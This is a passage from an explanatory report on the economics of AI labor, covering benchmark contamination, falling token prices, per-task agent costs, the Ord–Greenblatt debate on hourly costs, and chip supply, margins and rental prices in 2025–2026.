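A small model may do well on a test but badly at the work a buyer wants done. Epoch AI says heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall in price may be an artifact of the benchmarks. Some models have also been trained on test questions, which researchers call contamination. Epoch AI now thinks its 2025 price comparison is probably unusually vulnerable to this.

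Zhu looked for signs of contamination in the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the ability scale. Of the nine that could be checked, six gave different results for models of the same ability released in different years. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years. Removing the six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated price decline from between 40 and 59 percent a year, depending on the statistical treatment, to about 30 percent. The decline was then statistically distinguishable from zero under only one of the three treatments.

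The price decline also appears on Chatbot Arena, which has no answer key to memorize. People there compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In Epoch AI's data, the price of matching GPT-4's original Arena rating fell from $37.50 to $0.07 per million tokens between March 2023 and October 2024. Memorized test questions cannot explain a fall of that size. The ratings don't settle how small models perform in an office, however, because voters may reward a pleasant style and most of them aren't checking a long piece of work.

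Lower reliability can cancel a large saving on tokens. In the illustrative task from the first section, each attempt cost $8.33 in computing and $20 in checking, and buyers accepted 70 percent of attempts. If a new model cuts the computing cost tenfold and the acceptance rate stays the same, the cost of an accepted task falls from about $40 to about $30. But if buyers accept only 51 percent of the new model's attempts, they save nothing.

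### Scale or time

Busier chips cannot explain most of the decline. In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues compared the prices of older and newer open models in mid-2025, when all of them ran on current chips in the same market. For the same ability, the newer models were cheaper by a factor of about 3 to 12 for each year between releases. A popular new model may run in fuller batches than a less used old one, which would exaggerate the difference, but most of the difference probably comes from the models themselves.

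Some prices fall without any change in the model. The lowest price for Llama 2 7B, an open model, fell from $0.20 to $0.13 per million tokens between December 2023 and April 2024. Higher chip utilization, better serving software, or lower profit margins could have contributed.

The better case for a learning curve is that customers' spending pays for research and chips. It helps developers train the large models from which they distill small ones. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. A bigger market also makes more cost-saving research worth doing. For example, a developer might spend $20 million to train a smaller model that saves $1 per million tokens. It would recover the money in one month if it served 20 trillion tokens a month, but at 1 trillion it would need 20 months, and the model would probably be out of date by then.

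Other evidence suggests that much of the progress would have come anyway. Roodman and Bye say that coarser data show a similar rate of decline back to November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when few people were paying for language models. The cost of achieving a given score on games such as chess has fallen 7- to 10-fold a year, although hardly anyone pays for a language model to play chess. Evidently a task can get cheaper without heavy use of AI for that task. But customers who pay for coding may fund general research that also improves chess performance.

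A rough calculation shows how much of the decline learning from use could explain. Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If total past output grew at the same rate, it doubled 2.2 times a year. Solar panels have become about 20 percent cheaper with each doubling of total past output. The same rate for AI would lower costs 1.6-fold a year, which would account for nearly all of Zhu's 1.7-fold decline but leave about an eightfold annual fall unexplained in Roodman and Bye's figure. Capacity is only a stand-in for output, and nobody has shown that AI costs fall as fast with each doubling as solar costs do.

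Investors' money further complicates the case for learning. When developers spend more than they earn, as they did in 2024, research depends on the sales investors expect as well as on past sales. A learning curve based on past output would then miss part of the cause, because expected demand would lower costs before that demand arrived.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need monthly data on how much computing each developer used to produce an answer of fixed quality, along with its sales and research spending. Measuring computing instead of price would remove the effects of changes in margins and chip rents. For instance, rising rents in 2026 may have kept Zhu's index flat despite technical progress. Researchers would also need a change in demand with an outside cause, such as the Second World War in studies of manufacturing. This might happen if a government suddenly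 barred a developer from a large market for political reasons. If that developer's costs then fell more slowly than its rivals', sales were probably driving its progress. If they kept pace, shared research would be the more likely cause, although a developer can also benefit from its rivals' sales by copying their methods or distilling their models.

A single employer buys too little AI to affect a developer's research budget, so for that employer the cost of AI falls over time regardless of how much it buys. The cause of the decline matters more for the whole economy, because if use drives the decline, a slump in AI spending would also slow it.

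## What a whole task costs as tasks get longer and models get better

A firm's AI bill is the number of tasks it runs, multiplied by the tokens each task uses and the price of a token. Token prices have fallen, but bills can still rise because buyers replace chats with agents that use far more tokens, move to the newest model, and give it harder jobs. If token prices fall 20 percent while each task uses 50 percent more tokens, a task costs 20 percent more.

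The average test task cost 20 percent more on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, even though Anthropic cut the price of rereading cached text by 75 percent, according to measurements reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026).

### Token prices and task costs

The table shows late-2026 list prices per million tokens. The Fable price comes from Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the Opus price from the software firm CloudZero, and the OpenAI prices from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

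| Model | Input | Output | Change from previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | −20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | −20% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | −20% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | none |

Cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens for the two Claude models and $0.40 for Astra.

These prices are a poor guide to the cost of a task. Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes models' average cost per task on two sets of tests, a general index and a coding index. The next table shows its September results for slightly older models at maximum effort, the setting at which a model reasons longest. Amounts marked "about" are calculated from percentages that Artificial Analysis gives.

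| Model | Output price | General score | Cost per task | Coding score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $20 | 47 | about $2 | 55 | about $6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | 53 | $3.26 | 62 | $7.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $50 | 53 | $7.63 | 62 | about $12 |

GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its coding tasks cost only about 15 percent more because it used a third as many tokens. Fable 5.1 had the same output price and general score as Astra but cost more than twice as much per task. It wrote 78,000 tokens per task, compared with Astra's 27,000. At $50 per million tokens, output accounted for about $3.90 of Fable's $7.63 cost per task and $1.35 of Astra's $3.26. Most of the rest was presumably the cost of text the models read.

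These are all costs per attempt, including failed attempts. The general index includes 657 simulated office workflows in areas such as finance and sales. Artificial Analysis found that Astra met every objective without breaking a rule in 41.6 percent of them, and Fable 5.1 did so in 32.1 percent. If retries were independent, finishing a workflow would take an average of 2.4 attempts with Astra and 3.1 with Fable 5.1.

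In November, ten weeks after those measurements, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's general score at about 15 percent of the cost per task. A buyer satisfied with GPT-6 Astra's performance could therefore save about 85 percent by switching to the new Sol, at least on work like the general tests. On the coding index, the new Sol scored 3 points below its predecessor. A buyer who upgraded to GPT-6.2 Astra got a better model, but its list price was only 20 percent lower. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says both models also need fewer output tokens on demanding tasks, so the saving per task may be larger than the price cut.

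### How tokens add up over a long job

Because an agent keeps rereading earlier material, its token use can grow faster than the length of the job. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the agent's working text, 800 read from files and tools and 200 written by the agent. Over n steps, the agent rereads 1,000 × n(n − 1)/2 tokens. The table uses Fable 5.2's prices and assumes the cache always holds the old text.

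| Steps | New input | Output | Rereading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0.32 | $0.40 | $0.25 | $0.97 |
| 100 | $0.64 | $0.80 | $0.99 | $2.43 |
| 400 | $2.56 | $3.20 | $15.96 | $21.72 |

A task with eight times as many steps costs about 22 times as much, even with the same model and prices. Low prices for cached input therefore matter most on long jobs. At $1.00 per million tokens, the price of cached input on GPT-6 Astra, rereading earlier material across 400 steps would cost about $80. Agents can avoid much of this cost by replacing old material with a short summary, at the risk of losing a detail they need later.

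Heavy users do run up bills of this kind. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a programmer whose roughly 100 coding agents used 603 billion tokens in 30 days. At API prices, which developers pay for direct access to a model, the tokens cost $1.3 million, or about $13,000 per agent. The average price was $2.16 per million tokens, far below the usual price of output from a leading model, which suggests that most of the tokens were earlier text that the agents reread.

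### Ord's hourly cost

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that agents are becoming more expensive relative to the people they replace. He starts from measurements of models' time horizons by METR, a research group. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Horizons grew from a few seconds to a few hours in about seven years. Over the same period, the number of weights in leading models grew about 4,000-fold, and the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains offset some of that growth, but nobody had worked out how much.

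Ord divides the cost of a task at the model's horizon by the horizon's length to get a cost per hour of human work. If horizons and costs both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, new models can do longer tasks, but at prices fewer buyers would pay.

The data come from a METR chart that plots the horizon each model reaches against the money available per task. The line for people is nearly straight, at about $120 an hour, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. Every model's curve eventually flattens as spending rises. Ord finds the lowest hourly cost on each curve, which ranges from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Costs are much higher near the flat part of each curve, at $13 an hour for Grok 4 and $350 for o3.

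GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks of about 45 minutes and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task. The extra 75 minutes therefore cost about $230, or $184 an hour. This is well above the human rate of $120 an hour, which is also the average for the two-hour task.

Ord finds that models with longer horizons tend to have higher hourly costs, and calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. The sample is small, and Ord suspects that the OpenAI prices are several times too high because METR estimated them from the older o1 model. GPT-5 and o3 were among the most capable models in the sample, so inflated prices for those two could produce much of the trend.

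### Greenblatt's reply

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt judges the cost of AI as a fraction of the human cost of the same task. Larger tasks also cost more when people do them, so a rising AI cost per task isn't a problem by itself. If the fraction stays level as the tasks models can complete get longer, progress can continue without making AI uncompetitive. If longer tasks require a rising fraction, the gains will run out as the cost of AI approaches the human cost.

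Ord's hourly cost already corrects for task length, so the two measures are nearly the same. The dispute is about where on the cost curve recent progress took place. Greenblatt expects each model to have an efficient range, in which doubling the spending doubles the length of the task it can complete, followed by a range in which extra spending helps less and less. In this account, a better model mostly extends the efficient range. Greenblatt suspects this describes most of 2025, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably owed more to heavy spending. The curves in the article use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but are not evidence for either case.

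A hypothetical example shows when each of them would be right. A person costs $120 an hour, and a firm can use an older or a newer model.

| | One-hour task (person: $120) | Eight-hour task (person: $960) |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | $6 (5%) | $1,440 (150%) |
| Newer model | $6 (5%) | $48 (5%) |

The firm gives the older model only the one-hour tasks. It gives the newer model the eight-hour tasks as well, so the most it pays for a task rises from $6 to $48. AI still costs 5 percent of the human price, so Greenblatt is right. The next model could make even longer tasks feasible.

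Suppose instead that the eight-hour task costs $480 with the newer model. That is $60 an hour instead of $6, so the longer horizon came partly from higher spending, as Ord fears. If the next model repeated the pattern, it would do 64-hour tasks at $600 an hour, five times the human rate, and few firms would use it.

Even in this case, the high cost might be temporary. Epoch AI points out that Ord's data include only models that were at the frontier when they came out, and omit the cheaper models that later match them. If the cost of a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year, the $480 task would cost $48 to $96 a year later. Epoch AI doubts that the cost can keep falling that fast forever, because models below some size are probably too small to be good general agents.

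### Paying one model to think longer

A buyer can also get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer. OpenAI published a curve showing this for o1, an early reasoning model, on the AIME, a high school math competition. According to Epoch AI, 100 times as much computing per problem raised the score from about 20 to about 80 percent. If the curve is straight on a logarithmic scale, each additional 10 percentage points multiplies the cost by about 2.15.

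| Score | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1 |
| 40% | 4.6 |
| 60% | 22 |
| 70% | 46 |
| 80% | 100 |

The last ten points cost more than everything before them. OpenAI left the numbers off the cost axis, so the curve gives only ratios.

Current models are sold with a choice of effort levels. In September, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $0.82 per task at low effort and $3.26 at maximum. Buyers also trade cost against performance when they choose between models. On the same general index, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 38 for $0.18 a task, the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 for $0.25, and Astra at maximum effort scored 53 for $3.26. Moving from Luna to GLM costs about 2 cents per extra point, and moving from GLM to Astra costs about 27 cents. Whether a point is worth 27 cents depends on the job. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2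 is already not worth paying for on many tasks.

Human checking can make longer thinking worthwhile. In the first section's example, checking costs $20 per attempt. If buyers accept 70 percent of low-effort attempts, raising computing from $0.82 to $3.26 per attempt pays for itself if acceptance rises to about 78 percent. If checking were free, retrying at low effort would always be cheaper, as long as retries were independent.

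### AI cost as a share of human cost

METR's published records of individual test runs provide more direct evidence on the dispute. At list prices, successful runs by recent frontier models on tasks close to each model's time horizon cost roughly 3 percent of the human cost. This share has not risen as horizons have grown, which supports Greenblatt on the trend.

Ord's figures are higher largely because METR's chart shows a spending limit per task, and most runs cost much less than that. The limit has to be high enough to cover a few expensive successes on very long tasks, which raise the measured horizon. Ord then divides the limit by that horizon, which is much shorter than those tasks. GPT-5's median successful run on one- to two-hour tasks cost about $1.29, but reaching a horizon in that range took a limit of more than $10.

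The 3 percent figure still understates what an employer would pay because it leaves out failed runs and the cost of reviewing the output. It may also be low because models succeed mainly on tasks that are cheap for their length. The figure's steadiness over time is more reliable evidence than its level.

On less tidy work, the acceptance rate matters more than the computing cost. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, 21.3 percent for Opus 5.5, 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1. A client who tries Fable 5.2 first and hires a freelancer only when it fails saves the fee in 41 percent of cases. If fees are similar across projects, the client comes out ahead as long as each attempt, including the time spent judging it, costs less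 than 41 percent of the fee, compared with 18 percent for Fable 5.1.

For some jobs, no cost ratio exists yet. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and no model met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. An employer who requires that standard has to add human work to the output, and the cost of the task then depends mainly on how much human work is needed.

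### What agent spending can show

The fastest growth in AI use documented in detail is among AI researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at API prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. The research staff's agents together worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

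In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for Epoch AI in October, Yafah Edelman and Luke Emberson estimated the growth rate by fitting trends whose slope could change partway through. Doubling every month would multiply use about 4,000-fold in a year, so this growth cannot last long.

Growth was also uneven. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending rose to about $150 by June, stayed near that level into July and then climbed to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that the jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Astra's list price was 2.5 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, so if OpenAI valued tokens at list prices, switching from Sol to Astra would raise measured spending 2.5-fold even if token use stayed the same.

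API prices also differ from OpenAI's own costs, and researchers who don't pay the bill may use agents for work they would never buy. The figures still show that heavy users keep finding more for agents to do, which matters for chip demand.

We can't tell from OpenAI's spending alone whether a task is getting more expensive, because its researchers have been changing both the number and the kind of tasks they delegate. OpenAI reports that longer and higher-level tasks have become more common, and that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but the computing power available for experiments had also grown. To find the cost per task, OpenAI would have to divide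 its spending on tasks of a given length by the number of those tasks that were accepted. If spending doubled while the number of accepted tasks tripled, each one would cost a third less.

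## Making more AI chips

Once existing data centers are full, adding AI labor requires more chips. The long-run cost of AI labor therefore depends on whether chip makers can expand output without charging more per unit of computing power.

### From wafer to server

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips and pay other companies to manufacture them. Production starts with a wafer, a 12-inch disk of silicon on which machines print the circuits that do the arithmetic. An advanced wafer costs roughly $17,500 to $20,000 and yields dozens of usable pieces, called logic dies. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of these wafers. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026).

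SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast stacked memory that holds the model's weights and the users' caches. TSMC then mounts the dies and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Finally, server makers such as Dell and Supermicro put the finished chips on boards with ordinary processors and memory, plus networking equipment. More companies compete at this stage than at any earlier one.

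The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of component costs with supply figures from the *Methodology* for its chip components database. The last column shows how much of the world's 2025 supply went to the four American designers.

| Component | Makers | Share of component cost, late 2025 | Share of world supply used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | TSMC, a few others | 13% | 10% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 63% | 90% |
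| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 15% | 87% |

Making another chip takes months even when the factories have spare capacity. TSMC finishes the logic dies about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and packaging starts about eight weeks before. Adding capacity takes much longer. TSMC took a year to raise its packaging capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. A new wafer or memory plant usually takes at least two years to build and equip.

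Chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest stage of production. In the first quarter of 2025, the four designers used 99 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity. By the next quarter, TSMC had added enough capacity for the designers' share to fall to 83 percent, and memory became the main limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) projects that the memory shortage will last through 2027.

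### What a dollar of chips buys

The performance of AI chips has risen faster than their price. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much, adjusted for inflation, as the P100 did in 2016, and is roughly 200 times as powerful.

To measure what buyers get for their money, Epoch AI calculates the performance per dollar of all the AI chips sold in each quarter:

performance per dollar = Σ(Pᵢ × nᵢ) / Σ(cᵢ × nᵢ)

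Here nᵢ is the number of chips of type i sold, cᵢ is the price of one, and Pᵢ is its performance, defined as peak operations per second times the number of bits in each number it handles. The result is the average performance per dollar, weighted by spending. If buyers spend $3 billion on a chip with a performance per dollar of 1 and $1 billion on one with 2, the average is 1.25.

Average performance per dollar rose 49 percent a year from 2023 through 2025, according to a fitted trend with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, the cost of a unit of performance falls by about a third each year. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a rate of about 40 percent a year. Both rates are higher than the trend since the early 2010s, in which performance per dollar rose 32 percent a year, doubling about every two and a half years.

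Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled over a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300 chips. In late 2025, GB200s provided 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as H100s, and GB300s provided 2.33 times as much.

The formula uses peak speed, so it ignores the memory and communication limits that often slow agents. The B300 costs 16 percent more than the B200 but is faster mainly at 4-bit arithmetic, so a buyer who needs 8-bit arithmetic gains little speed for the higher price. When Epoch AI instead measures chips in H100-equivalents, both count as about 2.5 H100s.

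Prices are a bigger problem for estimating the supply curve. Epoch AI assigns most chips one price for their entire sales run, so its data cannot show a chip getting more expensive when demand jumps. The prices also exclude servers, and the series ends in 2025, before the worst of the memory shortage. The 49 percent figure therefore describes how new technology lowered the curve over time and is weak evidence about its slope.

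### How quickly capacity has grown

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). It grew about sixfold in 2023, when the H100 was new and ChatGPT had just set off a rush for chips. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia has since started selling Rubin, which brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

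This growth came partly from buying more chips and partly from buying better ones. Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly figures, in 2025 dollars, shows how much each contributed.

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Gain in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1-fold | 23% |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6-fold | 91% |

Performance per dollar improved least in the year when spending grew fastest. A rising supply curve would produce this pattern, but the release dates of Nvidia's chips explain it at least as well. Blackwell chips made up only a fifth of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and most of it a year later.

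Capacity to run agents has grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity, partly because chips' memory has grown more than their speed. The B300 does 8-bit arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as the H100 but has 3.6 times as much memory, 288 gigabytes instead of 80, so it can hold more agents' caches. Newer racks also link 72 chips closely, while a standard server links eight.

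Chips that suit agents need more high-bandwidth memory, the component in shortest supply. Nvidia's spending on this memory rose from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to about $24.3 billion in 2025, and its share of the world market rose from 46 to 69 percent. Some of the memory had gone to China until American export controls cut off those sales in December 2024. Nvidia and its rivals already use about 90 percent of the supply, so they can't increase their share as much again.

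### The shortages of 2026

The memory shortage is good evidence that the supply curve slopes upward over a year or two. According to SemiAnalysis, first-quarter 2026 contract prices for LPDDR5 and DDR5, two established kinds of ordinary memory, were heading for about four and five times their level a year earlier, respectively. AI servers use this memory, and the companies that make it also make HBM. Better technology normally makes memory cheaper, so demand must have outgrown what the factories could produce. In December 2025, a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the most significant in 25 years in the industry.

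Most of the fivefold rise in DDR5 prices over a year was probably profit for the memory makers, who could charge whatever the last buyer was willing to pay. The cost of making a chip is very unlikely to have risen that much. A company building a data center faces a higher marginal cost either way, but the cause affects how long the high price lasts. Large profits give memory makers a reason to expand, and major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines in them.

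SemiAnalysis found that server makers raised the prices of AI servers by significantly more than their component costs had risen, adding margin to protect themselves against further increases. Operators delayed or abandoned some projects because the higher prices made them less profitable. This kept chips out of the rental market while demand for them was rising.

Cloud companies that saw prices rising ordered hardware early to avoid paying more later, which pushed prices up further. Prices may therefore overstate how much more it costs to meet the actual need for computing, and they could fall quickly if those companies stop stocking up.

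Advanced wafers were a milder constraint until 2026, because AI chips used only about a tenth of them and AI chip designers could get more by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. That becomes harder as AI's share grows. If AI uses a third of a factory's output, doubling the number of AI chips means taking half of everyone else's share or building another factory. Live in the Future, a technology website, cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that AI will take 36 percent of TSMC's capacity for 3-nanometer chips, such as Nvidia's Rubin, in 2026, up from 5 percent in 2025. Part of that increase reflects designers moving from older 5-nanometer processes, so AI's share of all advanced wafers has risen less.

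Epoch AI argues that a computing shortage is likely if current trends continue, especially for agents that work with long texts. It expects the price of using the best models to rise while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper ones.

### How much of the price is profit

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for what it sells, was 74.8 percent in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Nvidia (2025) reported margins of 73.4 percent for the same quarter a year earlier and 74.6 percent for the year before that. These figures cover the whole company, but data center sales made up 93 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter.

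Gross margin also has to cover research, sales and administration. After those expenses, Nvidia's operating profit in the October 2025 quarter was 63 percent of revenue.

The component costs of a single chip suggest an even larger markup. Epoch AI estimates that an H200's components cost $3,480, about 13 percent of the $26,000 it uses as the 2025 price of the H100 and H200. The $3,480 leaves out testing, networking and the other parts of a server, so Nvidia's accounts are a better guide to its overall margin.

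Nvidia's margin barely changed while its revenue more than tripled in two years and memory became scarce. The shortage therefore doesn't seem to have created the margin, and Nvidia's strong market position explains it better. The steady margin also means that Nvidia's prices rose roughly in proportion to its costs. A company with a 75 percent gross margin charges $4 for every $1 of cost, so when its costs rise by $1, it has to raise its price by $4 to keep that margin.

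If memory makes up 63 percent of the H200's component cost, the average for AI chips in late 2025, then a doubling of memory prices would add about $2,200 to the cost of making the chip. If Nvidia passed on only that amount, the $26,000 price would rise by 8 percent, but if it kept a 75 percent margin on the extra cost, the price would rise by 34 percent. Nvidia's margin can therefore turn a modest increase in production cost into a large increase for buyers. Shilov reports that rising costs have already led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for its next fiscal year.

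### Google's and Amazon's chips

Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, so they don't pay Nvidia's markup. The table divides Epoch AI's cost figure for each chip by that chip's computing power in H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Cost to its first owner | H100-equivalents | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |
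| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |
| Google TPU v7 | $11,700 | 2.33 | $5,000 |

Google and Amazon seem to pay about a third as much for computing power from their own chips as Nvidia's customers pay for the same amount. But Epoch AI's comparison uses the sale price for Nvidia's chips and the price paid to manufacturing partners for Google's and Amazon's. If three-quarters of Nvidia's price is margin, its chips cost about $3,700 to $4,300 per H100-equivalent to make, slightly less than Google's or Amazon's. This estimate is rough because it applies a company-wide margin to a single chip, and the partners' prices also include some profit. Still, the comparison provides little evidence that custom chips are a cheaper way to produce computing power. Google and Amazon save mainly by avoiding Nvidia's markup.

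Customers benefit from that advantage only if Google and Amazon pass it on. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to other companies, which could push Nvidia to lower its prices. If Nvidia's gross margin fell from 75 to 50 percent and its costs stayed the same, its prices would fall by half. This one-time drop would equal about 1.7 years of technical progress at the recent rate.

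Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But TPUs need the same memory and packaging as Nvidia's chips. While memory limits production, an extra TPU mostly takes the place of another company's chip. Competition between chip designers can then do little to lower prices, because buyers want more chips than the memory supply allows, and more of the profit goes to whoever controls the memory.

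### The slope over several years

The best test of how chip prices respond to output in the long run is a chip whose design stays the same while its output grows. Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2023. In the third quarter of 2024, it sold about 791,000 H100s and H200s, 14 times as many. Over that period, Epoch AI's estimate of the price fell from $30,000 to $28,000. Suppliers evidently expanded output this much within 18 months without a lasting price increase.

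This evidence is imperfect because the H100 was scarce in 2023, so its starting price may have been unusually high, and production experience may have lowered costs enough to hide an upward slope. The later sales also include some H200s, which have more memory. But if the long-run curve were steep, a 14-fold increase in output should have raised the price noticeably.

Other stages also expanded. TSMC's packaging capacity grew about fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025. World output of advanced wafers more than doubled between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI infers the wafer figure from revenue by assuming fixed wafer prices, so it would count a price increase as extra wafers.

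The next expansion of AI chip production will probably be harder than the last. In 2023, AI chips were a small part of the semiconductor industry, so production could grow by using capacity from other products. AI chips now use most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so further growth requires new plants, many of which need machines from ASML. Those plants will cost more if they are built quickly, and their owners risk having them sit idle if demand for AI falls.

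Buyers are taking on some of that risk, which makes it safer for suppliers to build. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers have reached $540 billion, more than four times its revenue in the latest quarter. TSMC's packaging capacity was on course to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, around 40 percent more than a year earlier, but it grew much faster in the previous two years.

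The supply curve for chips is therefore steep over one or two years and probably close to flat over five, as long as suppliers keep building and no input stays scarce. New designs also lower the whole curve. If performance per dollar keeps rising 49 percent a year, the price of each chip could rise by almost half every year without making computing more expensive.

Even a lasting increase in chip prices would have a limited effect on the cost of AI labor. Over five years of constant use, a $43,000 chip costs about $1 an hour before interest, servers and power. Doubling its price would add about $2 to the $40 cost of the accepted task in the first section if competition kept chip rental prices in line with costs. In 2026, chips were too scarce for competition to do this.

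## Renting chips at short notice, 2025 to 2026

At the start of November 2026, the median price to rent a B300 chip without a commitment was $9.32 an hour, while the chip itself cost its owner roughly $1 an hour. Interest, servers and power explain only part of the difference. Much of the rest was a premium for getting chips immediately when other customers had already reserved most of them.

### Who rents for how long

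The sellers are hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) and neoclouds (younger firms, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out AI chips). SemiAnalysis divides their contracts into three groups by length.

On-demand rentals and contracts under three months mostly use leftover capacity, and suit customers with a sudden or temporary need. AI startups and smaller labs typically sign for one to three years. The large AI labs dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, which often cover 50 or 100 megawatts (about 24,000 or 48,000 GB300 chips). Neoclouds like these long contracts because they can borrow against the guaranteed income.

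Prices on shorter rental terms are a better guide to marginal cost because a firm that needs more computing this month has to bid for chips that nobody has reserved. Suppose customers hold 90 percent of all chips on long contracts and total demand rises by 5 percent. The extra demand all falls on the remaining 10 percent, where it amounts to a 50 percent increase. Short-term rents can then jump while the average customer's bill barely changes.

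*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) collects prices from company disclosures, in dollars per megawatt of capacity per year. The last column converts them to dollars per chip-hour, using SemiAnalysis' figure of about 480 GB300s per megawatt.

| Commitment | Deal | Price per megawatt-year | Rough price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | CoreWeave, third quarter of 2026 | about $40 million | $9.50 |
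| 3 years | IREN, recent contracts | over $20 million | over $4.75 |
| 5 years | IREN to Nvidia | $18.2–18.7 million | $4.30–4.45 |
| 5 years or more | Nscale, average | $13.5 million | $3.20 |
| 5 years | IREN to Microsoft | $9.7 million | $2.30 |

These deals differ in length, signing date, and chip type, and the companies don't all measure megawatts the same way. Nvidia pays the neocloud IREN almost twice as much as Microsoft does for the same five-year term.

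A five-year price would be lower than a short-term price even if chips were plentiful, because the customer pays the same rent in the fifth year, when the chip is old, as in the first. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from Ornn, a firm that publishes computing prices, estimated in September that a B300 cost 54 percent as much per hour on a five-year contract as on a one-month contract, and 81 percent as much on a one-year contract. Aging affects one-year prices less, and unlike on-demand prices, they change as soon as customers negotiate new deals.

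### Why the price indexes disagree

No exchange records every rental, so each index publisher has to decide what counts as a price. When CF Benchmarks (2026) introduced another H100 index in July, it noted that no single transparent reference price was widely established.

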